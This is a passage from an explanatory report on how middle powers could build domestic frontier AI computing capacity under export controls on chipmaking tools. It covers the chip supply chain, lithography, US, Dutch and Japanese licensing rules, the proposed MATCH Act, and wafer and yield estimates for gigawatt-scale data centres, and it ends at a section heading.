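# How middle powers can build frontier AI computing capacity at home under export controls on chipmaking tools

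## What frontier compute consists of and who makes the tools for it

Frontier compute means enough advanced AI chips, working together, to train and run models close to the best available. These chips, called accelerators, are designed for the repetitive arithmetic of AI, and Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Nearly every country that wants them has to buy them. American companies design most of them, and one Taiwanese company manufactures the great majority. The machines in its factories come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, whose governments restrict exports of those machines. Other countries can try to enter this supply chain at several points, from running foreign chips in domestic data centers to building chipmaking machines.

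### From design to data centre

To design an accelerator, engineers describe what the circuit should do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software helps turn that description into a layout of transistors and wires. Three firms hold about 70% of the EDA market: Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and Mentor Graphics, an American subsidiary of the German company Siemens. The figure comes from *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a compendium of market data by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, who argues that the chip industry cannot do without Taiwan. American companies also took about 69% of chip design revenue in 2024, compared with 17% for Taiwanese companies and 12% for Chinese ones.

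Most companies that design chips do not own a fab, the factory that makes chips on discs of silicon. They send their layouts to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For accelerators, the foundry is usually TSMC of Taiwan. TSMC had 72.3% of world foundry revenue in the first quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung of South Korea with 6.5% and SMIC of China with 5.1%. Those shares include many simple chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates TSMC's share at roughly 90% for the most advanced processes. The industry names each generation of process, or node, in nanometres, though no part of a 3 nm chip has to measure three nanometres. The leading American accelerators are made on nodes in the 5 nm to 3 nm range.

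The fab buys its blank discs, or wafers, from a handful of suppliers, led by Shin-Etsu Chemical and Sumco of Japan and GlobalWafers of Taiwan. It then builds the circuit in layers. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch toolmaker's annual report for 2025, describes the cycle for each layer. A machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the resist. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. The fab may then fire ions into the silicon to tune its electrical behaviour. It then strips the remaining resist and starts on the next layer. The whole process takes hundreds of steps and can last six months.

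Between steps, instruments check whether each layer lines up with the one below and whether its lines are the right width, because a single misplaced edge can ruin a chip. Each chip's worth of circuitry on a wafer is called a die. The share of dies that work, called the yield, largely determines whether a process is profitable.

Each step needs its own machines. ASML leads in lithography, the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research are strong in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, is strong in measurement and inspection. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks these four and Tokyo Electron of Japan as the top five, in a market worth $136.2 billion that year. By Tung's count of the twenty largest toolmakers in 2024, American firms made 43% of the sales, Dutch firms 26%, Japanese firms 21% and Chinese firms 3.5%. Japan's position is stronger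 than its share of machine sales suggests, because four Japanese companies supply about three-quarters of the world's high-end photoresist and almost all of the resist for the most advanced lithography. A fab needs all of these tools and materials at once, so even the best lithography machine is of little use to an owner who cannot buy the resist or etching tools to match.

A finished processor die cannot do much AI work by itself, because it needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. AI accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed very close to the processor. Three companies make HBM for the leading accelerators: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Advanced packaging joins the memory and processor into one module. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side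 on a thin slice of silicon that carries dense, short wires between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space.

Supply ran short in memory and packaging, which a country planning its own chips could easily overlook. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. By the end of that year, HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of their chips, and Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. A country that learned to make only the processor would still have to wait with other buyers for memory and packaging.

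The last stage is the data centre, where technicians mount the modules in racks with other processors, networking and cooling. One AI server rack contains more than 4,500 packaged chips, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), written for the American chip industry's trade association. LaRocca puts chips at more than 95% of a rack's value and over half of all capital spending on AI data centres. So a country that builds and powers its own data centres but imports the chips still sends most of its equipment spending abroad.

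### DUV, EUV and computation per watt

Lithography gets most of the attention in this subject because it sets how fine the pattern can be. The limit follows from a short formula, which ASML's *Rayleigh criterion equation* gives as

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can gather and focus. k₁ accounts for everything else about the process and has a physical minimum of 0.25. An engineer can print finer lines by shortening the wavelength, enlarging the optics or lowering k₁ towards that minimum.

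Deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography uses light of 248 or 193 nm and focuses it with lenses. Its most precise form, immersion DUV, keeps a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the numerical aperture from below 1 to 1.35. With 193 nm light and k₁ at its minimum, the formula gives a smallest feature of about 36 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nm. For EUV, the same formula gives about 10 nm for the standard machine, which has a numerical aperture of 0.33, and about 6 nm for the newest type, which has one of 0.55. The smallest features made in real processes are somewhat larger than these limits.

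A fab without EUV can still go below 36 nm through multi-patterning, which builds one fine layer from several coarser exposures or etching steps. This takes more masks and process steps, and each added step is another chance of a defect. DUV machines still print most of the layers in chips, and advanced fabs use both kinds of machine on the same wafer, with EUV for the most intricate layers.

EUV light is hard to make and steer. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes how one laser pulse in the machine flattens a falling droplet and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off the light, a process repeated 50,000 times a second. Air, glass and most other materials absorb EUV light, so the optics are mirrors in a vacuum. Each mirror has over 100 layers. According to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, if a mirror were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. The German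 company ZEISS makes these optics, so even the Netherlands does not build the machine alone.

ASML is the only commercial supplier of EUV machines. A standard one costs between 170 and 200 million euros and the newest type about 350 million, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. In 2025 the company shipped 48 EUV and 131 immersion DUV systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nikon plans to undercut ASML on price*. Nikon of Japan is the only other company outside China that builds 193 nm machines, but for now it offers little alternative. *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Nikon sold no immersion machines in its 2026 fiscal year. In practice, buyers of the more precise DUV tools depend on ASML almost as much as buyers of EUV do.

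Finer lines allow smaller transistors, the electrical switches that make up a logic chip. Switching a transistor means charging or discharging a small capacitance, and the energy this takes grows with the capacitance and with the square of the voltage. A smaller transistor with shorter wires has less capacitance, so each operation uses less energy, and more transistors fit on the die. New nodes still save energy, but less than they once did, because voltages have fallen only slowly since the mid-2000s. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity can perform more operations per second when each one uses less energy.

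A builder with less advanced chips can partly compensate by using more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which appeared in July 2025, links 384 of the company's Ascend 910C accelerators to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 GPUs, which Tung notes are individually more powerful. A state that cannot get the best chipmaking tools may therefore still be able to build a large computer, though it would spend more on silicon and power.

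### Middle powers and what they hold

A middle power is a state with real economic or technical weight that is neither the United States nor China. Chatham House, a London think tank, defines middle powers in AI as countries that cannot compete with those two but still aim to influence how AI develops and who governs it. It compares the European Union as a bloc and sixteen individual countries: Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan is listed individually, but both belong in this discussion because of their importance in chipmaking, regardless of Taiwan's disputed statehood.

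Middle powers start from very unequal positions. Japan and the Netherlands have leading toolmakers, and South Korea and Taiwan have leading fabs. Most of the others have neither, though several have a useful part of the chip supply chain. Germany has ZEISS, which makes optics, Singapore has ASMPT, which makes packaging equipment, and Israel has Tower, a foundry with 0.8% of the world market.

Few countries are strong in both chipmaking and toolmaking, and those with the best fabs equip them with foreign machines. Fabs in South Korea and Taiwan accounted for nearly half of the world's spending on chipmaking tools in the first quarter of 2026, according to figures in Tung. Japan, home to Tokyo Electron, accounted for about 6%, and all of Europe, home to ASML, for under 3%. Marijan, Pullen and colleagues (2024) concluded in *When the chips are down* that no country, including the United States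 and China, was near self-sufficiency in chips. Chatham House calls complete independence in AI as a whole unachievable for most countries, but allows that they can have some control and leverage.

### Four degrees of domestic compute

If complete independence is unattainable, computing capacity can only be domestic to a degree. It is useful to distinguish four degrees, because each leaves a different foreign party able to stop the supply.

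| Degree | What the state has at home | What still comes from abroad | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips in a home data centre | Buildings, electricity, operators | The chips and everything behind them | United Arab Emirates, with the Stargate project in Abu Dhabi |
| Home-designed chips made abroad | The design as well | Manufacture, and often memory, packaging and design software | United States, for the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan |
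| Chips made at home on foreign tools | A fab as well | Machines, spare parts, service, many materials | Taiwan for processors, South Korea for memory |
| Chips made at home on home-made tools | The machines as well | In principle, nothing essential | Nowhere at the frontier; China is trying |

The United States is in the second row, which suggests how demanding the lower two are. No real country fits the rows exactly. Taiwan makes the processors but relies on South Korean and American companies for the memory beside them, and a state could reach the third degree for older chips while importing every accelerator it uses.

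The rows differ mostly in how an interruption in supply would affect the buyer. An owner of imported chips can keep running them after sales stop, but cannot replace or add to them. A company that designs its own chips but has no fab needs another company to agree to manufacture them. A fab with foreign machines can keep operating for a time, but an EUV machine comes with permanent ASML staff, as Marijan and colleagues point out, so the supplier still has leverage after delivery.

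Official plans often divide computing capacity differently. The British government's AI action plan divides it by ownership and location into capacity that is publicly owned or publicly allocated, private capacity in Britain, and capacity abroad through partners. All three kinds could run entirely on imported chips.

Governments say they want some degree of this partly for military and legal security. Britain's 2025 defence review treats advanced AI as essential to future defence. Other governments worry about the 2018 US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities compel companies headquartered in the United States to hand over data they store abroad. A domestic data centre addresses that worry only if its operator is headquartered elsewhere.

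The economic case rests on growth from using AI and a share of the semiconductor industry's income. Building a fab is not obviously the best way to earn that income. In 2022, logic chip design produced 30% of the industry's value added, compared with 19% for wafer fabrication and 12% for manufacturing equipment, according to a Boston Consulting Group breakdown that Tung reproduces.

Countries also fear being cut off, as Chinese buyers of HBM already have been by American export controls. South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI in June 2025, and Chatham House reports that its lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty, in which no critical part of the system depends on a foreign company or government. South Korea has two of the three leading HBM makers and the world's second-largest foundry, but it still buys its EUV machines from the Netherlands.

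## How export controls on chipmaking tools reach a third country

Under export controls on chipmaking tools, a company needs a licence from its own government to ship a listed machine abroad. The government can refuse the licence, attach conditions or withdraw it later. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each run such a system. The United States also applies its rules to some machines made in other countries, on the grounds that American technology went into them. The controls can therefore affect a country they don't target, for example because its companies own fabs in China or because its own order for a machine has to wait for a Dutch licence.

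### The American licensing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the US export control system for chipmaking tools. Whether a machine needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who the buyer is and what the buyer will make with it.

BIS's list of controlled goods puts most advanced chipmaking machines in category 3B001. Its entries for DUV lithography cover machines that can print features of 45 nm or less, calculated with the formula given earlier and k₁ set at 0.25. This includes immersion machines, which can print features of 36 nm, but excludes 193 nm machines without water under the lens, whose numerical aperture of about 0.93 gives a smallest feature of 52 nm. The entries then divide immersion machines by overlay, which is how closely a machine can line up one layer with the next.

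BIS also sorts destinations into country groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. For most advanced chipmaking tools, the strictest licence requirement applies to that group and to Macau. None of the sixteen middle powers in Chatham House's comparison is in D:5.

A machine that is not on the list can still need a licence because of its end use. Under the October 2022 rules, a supplier needs a licence for almost any American item that it knows will help make advanced chips at a fab in China. BIS defined advanced chips as logic chips of the 16/14 nm generation or better, flash memory with 128 or more layers, and working memory (DRAM) of 18 nm or less. It has since changed the test for DRAM.

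The Entity List restricts sales to named buyers. Once BIS lists a company, suppliers need a licence to send it nearly anything under American jurisdiction, including goods that anyone else could buy freely. A committee of government agencies decides who goes on the list and does not need a court's approval. BIS added Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020.

BIS also sets a review policy for each license requirement. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application without that presumption. A separate rule limits the help American citizens and residents may give to advanced Chinese fabs.

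### The foreign direct product rule

American export controls affect Dutch and Japanese toolmakers because they apply to some foreign products as well as to goods leaving the United States. BIS extends the controls abroad in two ways. One is the *de minimis* rule, which covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. BIS can lower that share to zero for particular goods.

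The foreign direct product rule goes further, because it can cover products that contain no American parts. It applies to goods made abroad that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a plant whose main equipment is itself the direct product of such technology or software. BIS applied this rule to Huawei in 2020. TSMC, which was making Huawei's chips in Taiwan with American machines, stopped taking Huawei's orders.

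In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a version of its foreign direct product rule for chipmaking tools. It covers listed machines from any country if they are going to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China) and contain even one chip made with American software or equipment. Nearly every chip is made that way, so few modern machines fall outside the rule.

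BIS then exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and about thirty other countries, most of them European, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A South Korean toolmaker therefore needs an American licence to sell a listed machine to China, while Tokyo Electron generally needs only a Japanese licence to ship a comparable machine there from Japan. The United States can withdraw the exemption.

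A foreign company that ignores the rule risks fines and losing access to American parts and software. ASML could hardly operate without them, since its subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego.

### Dutch and Japanese licences

The Dutch government imposed the first important restriction on chipmaking tools for China. EUV machines were already on an international list of goods with military uses, so ASML needed a licence to sell one to China. The government granted a licence in 2018, but American officials objected, and the government let it expire in 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

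The American rules of October 2022 went well beyond EUV, but the United States adopted them alone, so American toolmakers lost sales that Dutch and Japanese competitors could still make. After months of negotiation, the Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to adopt their own controls.

Japan's export controls on chipmaking tools took effect in July 2023 and cover 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography. The rules do not name China, but exporters need a separate licence for each sale there. They can use simplified licences that cover many shipments to 42 countries and regions, including South Korea and Taiwan.

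The Dutch controls followed in September 2023. They cover certain deposition tools and the more precise immersion DUV machines (those with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less), along with software and specially designed parts. ASML needs a licence to send such a machine anywhere outside the European Union, even to an ally. The government can also revoke a licence after granting it. Around the end of 2023, it partly revoked one for China before ASML had shipped the last machines.

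In October 2023 BIS expanded its list of tools and extended the requirement, which already covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. It also set the *de minimis* share at zero for immersion machines with an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nm bound for advanced Chinese fabs. This brought two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, under US controls before the Dutch rules covered them. For about ten months, ASML needed US permission to ship these Dutch-built machines to certain Chinese customers.

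The American licence requirement did not apply if the exporting country controlled the same machine itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government regained the right to decide on exports of both models by adding them to its own control list, a restriction much like the American one. ASML then applied to the Dutch government again for licences.

The December 2024 package put controls on 24 types of tool and three types of software, added 140 names to the Entity List, and introduced the new foreign direct product rule. BIS has not substantially updated its chip controls since then, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

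### One scanner, three destinations

In practice, a state can buy a machine freely, buy it only with a license decided case by case, or be denied it. Which of these applies depends on the machine as well as the state. Sales of the same immersion DUV scanner to different customers show the difference most clearly.

If the fab that TSMC and its European partners are building in Dresden, Germany, orders the scanner, ASML can deliver it without a Dutch licence, because the licence requirement applies only to exports from the European Union. ASML's engineers can also install the scanner and later supply spare parts and software updates without a licence. An American-made light source for the scanner would not normally need an American licence to enter Germany either. The fab still could not resell the scanner to China without a licence, and it would risk American penalties if it made restricted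 chips for Huawei.

India's purchases require a licence. If an Indian fab orders the same scanner, ASML applies to the Dutch government and explains who will use the machine and for what. Officials consider whether the buyer might divert it to another country or to military use. They have little obvious reason to refuse a commercial fab making older chips, but the buyer cannot count on delivery until they decide. The licence must also cover the controlled parts and software that the scanner will need later, so the Dutch government retains some control over its operation after export. South Korea and Taiwan are formally subject to the same licensing, but their licences are routine, and they have built the world's leading fabs under them.

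China is denied the most advanced tools. If SMIC orders the scanner for an advanced fab, ASML needs a Dutch licence that it is unlikely to get. SMIC still runs similar scanners that it bought before the rules tightened. ASML can currently service them because the Dutch and Japanese governments let their companies maintain machines in Chinese fabs, even where they would no longer permit the sale. ChinaTalk points out that the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA cannot service their machines in advanced Chinese fabs.

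Russia is worse off than China, because European Union sanctions forbid selling it the scanner, parts for it or technical help with it. China can still buy many less advanced tools, and Chinese customers provided about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

### South Korean fabs in China

Samsung and SK Hynix show how these rules can reach the companies of an American ally. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. These plants, which supply a large part of both companies' output, are in China, use American tools, and make products advanced enough to meet the October 2022 thresholds.

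SK Hynix had met the problem even earlier. In 2021, Reuters reported that American officials objected to the company's plan to install EUV machines in Wuxi, China. The machines were Dutch and their owner was South Korean, but the location in China was enough for the officials to object.

When BIS issued the October 2022 rules, it gave the South Korean companies a one-year authorisation to keep supplying their Chinese fabs. In October 2023 it replaced this with "validated end-user" status, which let approved plants receive listed American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. The new status had no expiry date, so investors could reasonably have considered the matter settled.

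BIS announced in August 2025 that it would end the arrangement on 31 December. It estimated that the change, which also affected other companies, would add about 1,000 licence applications a year. BIS said it intended to approve what the existing fabs needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. In late December it gave both companies annual licences for 2026.

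The fabs have kept working, but the United States replaced their open-ended permission with permission for one year, without accusing either company of breaking a rule. Memory makers must upgrade constantly to stay competitive, so a fab that is allowed to operate but not upgrade loses value over time. A middle power that puts fabs in China, or lets its companies do so, gives the United States a say in how those fabs develop.

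### How servicing gives a supplier state power over a finished fab

Export controls can affect a machine that a company has already bought and installed, because the machine needs its maker's support for as long as it runs. Resident engineers from ASML and Tokyo Electron calibrate the tools, do preventive maintenance and replace worn parts. Some parts wear out on a predictable schedule, such as the components of an immersion scanner's laser, whose replacements come from Cymer or from Gigaphoton of Japan.

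Fabs also depend on the toolmaker for software. The maker's updates correct faults and keep a machine's alignment and measurement systems working together, and its engineers use diagnostic software to find out why a tool has drifted. If a fab loses this support, its scanner may still switch on, but yield can fall, and trouble with one type of tool can hold up the whole line.

Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory company, was still bringing its DRAM plant into operation when BIS put it on the Entity List in October 2018. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, suspended joint development, and the planned mass production stalled. In 2024, more than five years after the listing, an American judge acquitted Jinhua of stealing trade secrets from Micron.

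The flash memory maker YMTC lost support from KLA and Lam Research after the October 2022 rules, but it already had a working production line and kept producing. It had more trained staff and operating experience than Jinhua, and could still get help from other foreign suppliers. The comparison suggests that a fab is most vulnerable while engineers are installing its tools and learning to run them, a stage every new entrant must pass through.

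It is unclear how quickly a mature fab would fail if all its foreign suppliers left. ChinaTalk reports that some experts expect the advanced tools in Chinese fabs to be inoperable within a year, but it doubts the fabs would stop altogether. Most field engineers in China are Chinese and could work for the fabs directly. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copied parts, and Beijing RSLaser might supply some replacement light sources. Chinese companies also make capable etching and deposition tools. Lithography machines are much harder to replace, so losing ASML's could set advanced Chinese chipmaking back by years.

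Most middle powers would have less to fall back on than China, which has a large domestic tool industry and thousands of experienced engineers. A country with its first advanced fab might have neither. It could stockpile spare parts before a dispute began, but the parts that wear out fastest would eventually run short, and it would still need engineers who know why a machine is losing accuracy.

### The MATCH Act

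The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill in the US Congress, mainly targets the gap between American and allied rules on servicing. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, lists sponsors from both parties in both chambers.

The bill would give the Netherlands, Japan and other toolmaking allies a deadline to match American controls, after which the United States would extend its own controls to their products. The Commerce and State Departments would first list the fabs to cut off and the tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot make in large numbers at comparable quality. American diplomats would then ask allies to control exports of the listed tools to whole countries, and to require licences for supplying and servicing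 the listed fabs.

At the deadline the departments would have to certify that all the allies had complied or name those that had not. Against products from a country on that second list, the United States would take three measures:

- control the listed tools across the countries of concern, either by claiming authority over the machines themselves or by restricting the American components inside them;
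- require an American licence for servicing equipment in the listed fabs;
- prohibit exports to those fabs of anything that American rules can reach.

That last category includes any foreign product with controlled American content, however little, and any that contains a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. The bill would thus use the principle behind the foreign direct product rule while removing the protection that Dutch and Japanese exporters now have. If an ally later adopted matching controls, the United States could lift the American ones, but it would have to restore them if the ally weakened its rules.

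An "allied supplier country" is any country that produces listed equipment, including components, and is not a country of concern. Germany could qualify because of ZEISS's optics, even though it makes no complete advanced lithography scanners.

The terms have changed since the spring. The table compares the original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), with two revisions. One is the committee version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The other is the June version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Baumgartner proposed adding to the annual defence bill.

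| Provision | Original text, March | Committee version, April | Version for the defence bill, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to align | 150 days | 240 days | 240 days |
| One extension allowed | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Policy on export licences | Denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing of listed fabs | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required; agencies to certify a presumption of denial | Same as April |
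| Tools covered at a minimum | All tools already needing a licence for a country of concern; all immersion DUV; several etching and deposition tools | Tools already facing a presumption of denial; categories 3B001 and 3B002; further DUV scanners | The two categories and the DUV scanners |
| Chinese companies named in the text | Fifteen | None | None |

The committee softened the bill in several places but kept immersion DUV machines as a target. The original text covers them all, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". The later versions cite an entry in the American list and remove some of its technical conditions, which appears to bring in older immersion scanners as well. The bill still covers SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, by reference to an earlier law rather than by name. It would also cut off Chinese toolmakers from foreign components.

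All three versions define servicing to include installation, repair, calibration, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether the engineer works in the fab or remotely, so a Dutch engineer advising SMIC by telephone could need a licence.

The law would exempt existing fabs in China that remain under foreign ownership, including Samsung's and SK Hynix's current plants. It would not exempt any fab the two companies built after it took effect, and they would still need their annual licences.

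The United States can claim such authority over allied companies more easily than it can use it. ChinaTalk cites a 1982 case in which the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to continue, and the United States withdrew the order within months. The comparison is imperfect because the Netherlands and Japan have already accepted a good deal of American authority over chip tools. Still, to use that authority, the United States would have to be willing to punish ASML, whose machines American chipmakers also need.

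The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the amended bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026). In July, supporters moved to add it to the defence bill along with two measures on AI chips (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The White House opposed all three measures, according to Semafor, and the Dutch government lobbied against the amended bill.

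The MATCH Act's prospects were still unsettled in early December. On 8 December IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, thought the bill too broad and that Congress might postpone it until 2027. A day later The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had included the bill in its final version of the defence bill and that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. Until the Act becomes law, ASML can continue servicing its Chinese customers under Dutch rules. If it became law at the end of December with the 240-day period intact, allies would have until late August 2027 to align, or late October if the United States granted the full extension.

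## How much chipmaking a frontier compute base requires

The largest AI data centres of late 2026 each draw about one gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Filling one of these data centres with accelerators takes about 34,000 wafers of processor dies, which a modern fab can make in under two months. This is a small order for the chip industry, but the memory and packaging for the same accelerators take up a much larger share of world supply. A fab is also hard to justify for one country's use alone, because it has to sell several times what that country is likely to buy.

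### The largest AI sites

Analysts compare data centres by electrical power or in H100-equivalents, because different data centres hold different chips. An H100-equivalent is the arithmetic capacity of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip that first shipped in 2022.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware. SpaceX's Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824 MW. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The figures for the sites are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about four in five should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

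Colossus 2, in the United States, has the most computing capacity of any data centre. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Horinger at 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Since a recent Nvidia accelerator is equivalent to between 2.5 and 4 H100s, Colossus 2 probably holds 300,000 to 500,000 physical chips. It also gets about 2.5 times as much computation from each megawatt as Horinger does, so a gigawatt of older chips provides much less computing capacity than a gigawatt of new ones.

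Frontier data centers are growing quickly. The largest had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Sites already under construction would grow more slowly. The largest of these, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 GW in 2028. Even so, clusters will be larger by the time a state finishes a fab it orders today.

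One gigawatt is a modest threshold for frontier compute. OpenAI used about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. It spread that capacity over several rented sites, though, and used much of it to serve customers. A state with one gigawatt could train large models, but would have less capacity for experiments and users than a leading company.

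Few countries are near even that level. Epoch AI estimates that about 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 went to the United States and 10% to China, leaving 18% for all other countries. If those shares hold for the world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents (Stanford HAI, 2026), the other countries together have about three million, less than the capacity of three sites like Colossus 2.

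Some of that capacity belongs to American companies. Five of them owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located, according to Epoch AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the share under American and Chinese control at about 90%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects little change by 2031, with about 5% in Europe and about 11% in the rest of the world outside the United States and China.

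### Dies per wafer and yield

The number of dies on a wafer is roughly

N = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

where d is the wafer's diameter and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second allows for the incomplete dies around the edge. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for 88 dies of 800 mm² by area alone, but it loses about 24 at the edge and holds about 65. A die of 800 mm² is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one piece, and leading accelerators use two of them.

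Some of the 65 will have defects. The simplest formula for the yield is

Y = e^(−SD)

where D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The formula assumes that defects fall at random and that one is enough to ruin a die. At 0.1 defects per cm², 45% of the dies work, or about 29 per wafer. At 0.3 defects per cm², only 9% work, or about 6. For 100,000 accelerators with two dies each, the cleaner process uses about 6,900 wafers and the dirtier one about 34,000. Three times the defects means five times the wafers.

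Defects reduce yield more on large dies than on small ones, so a good yield on phone chips doesn't imply a good yield on AI accelerators. In an example from Epoch AI, a fab gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone processor. At the same defect density, its yield on an 800 mm² die would be 12%.

Spare circuitry reduces the losses from defects. Chip designers build an accelerator from many copies of the same arithmetic block and include more than the product needs, so the manufacturer can switch off faulty ones. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 such blocks, and the main version has 132 of them active. A die with a few faulty blocks can therefore still be sold. Defects in the shared parts of the die, such as the connections to memory, can still ruin it. The table below assumes, for illustration, that defects in half of the die's area do no harm.

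A designer can also split the processor into smaller dies. Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its 2025 accelerator to two of about 400 mm² in its 2026 model, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. Four 400 mm² dies have the same total area as two 800 mm² dies, but a defect ruins only half as much silicon.

| Wafers for 100,000 accelerators | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.3 defects per cm² |
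|---|---|---|
| Two 800 mm² dies, every block must work | 6,900 | 34,000 |
| Two 800 mm² dies, faults in half the area tolerated | 4,600 | 10,200 |
| Four 400 mm² dies, every block must work | 4,200 | 9,300 |

Either practice cuts the dirtier process's disadvantage from a factor of five to a little over two. However, a chip with blocks switched off is slower, and four dies are harder to join than two. Real defects tend to cluster, so more dies are free of defects than the formula predicts. For advanced processes in general, Epoch AI uses yields of 50% to 85%, with large dies at the lower end.

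The extra wafers that poor yield requires are harder to produce than to pay for. At Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, a working 800 mm² die costs about $600 on the cleaner process and $3,000 on the dirtier one. An accelerator uses two, so its dies would cost $6,000 instead of $1,200, compared with a selling price of roughly $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. A government that wanted the chips badly enough could pay the extra $4,800 per accelerator. But making five times as many wafers takes more fab space and more machines, some of which may be under export control.

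### Scaling up to one gigawatt

Running an accelerator takes more electricity than its chip uses, because the server and network around it also draw power. *Power & grid demand*, a compilation of data on AI clusters, lists a Tesla cluster with 10,000 H100s at 15 MW, or 1.5 kW per accelerator. At that rate, one gigawatt supports about 667,000 H100s. Each H100 has only one large die, so making that many would take about 23,000 wafers at 0.1 defects per cm² and 113,000 at 0.3.

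Newer accelerators with two dies draw more power each, but less per die. Assuming each accounts for 2 kW, a gigawatt supports 500,000 of them. Their million dies would take about 34,000 wafers on the process with fewer defects, or 170,000 on the one with more.

An independent calculation is close to the lower figure. Tom's Hardware starts from 25.1 million processor wafers a year for Terafab, a factory that SpaceX and Tesla plan to build in Texas. The eventual goal is for each year's output of chips to draw a total of one terawatt, or 1,000 GW. That is about 25,000 wafers per gigawatt with perfect yield, or 31,000 if 80% of the dies work.

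These quantities are small compared with global production. Epoch AI estimates that fabs worldwide produced about 1.1 million wafers on 3 nm and 5 nm processes in the last quarter of 2025. At good yield, a gigawatt's worth of processors would have used about three days of that output.

### How many scanners

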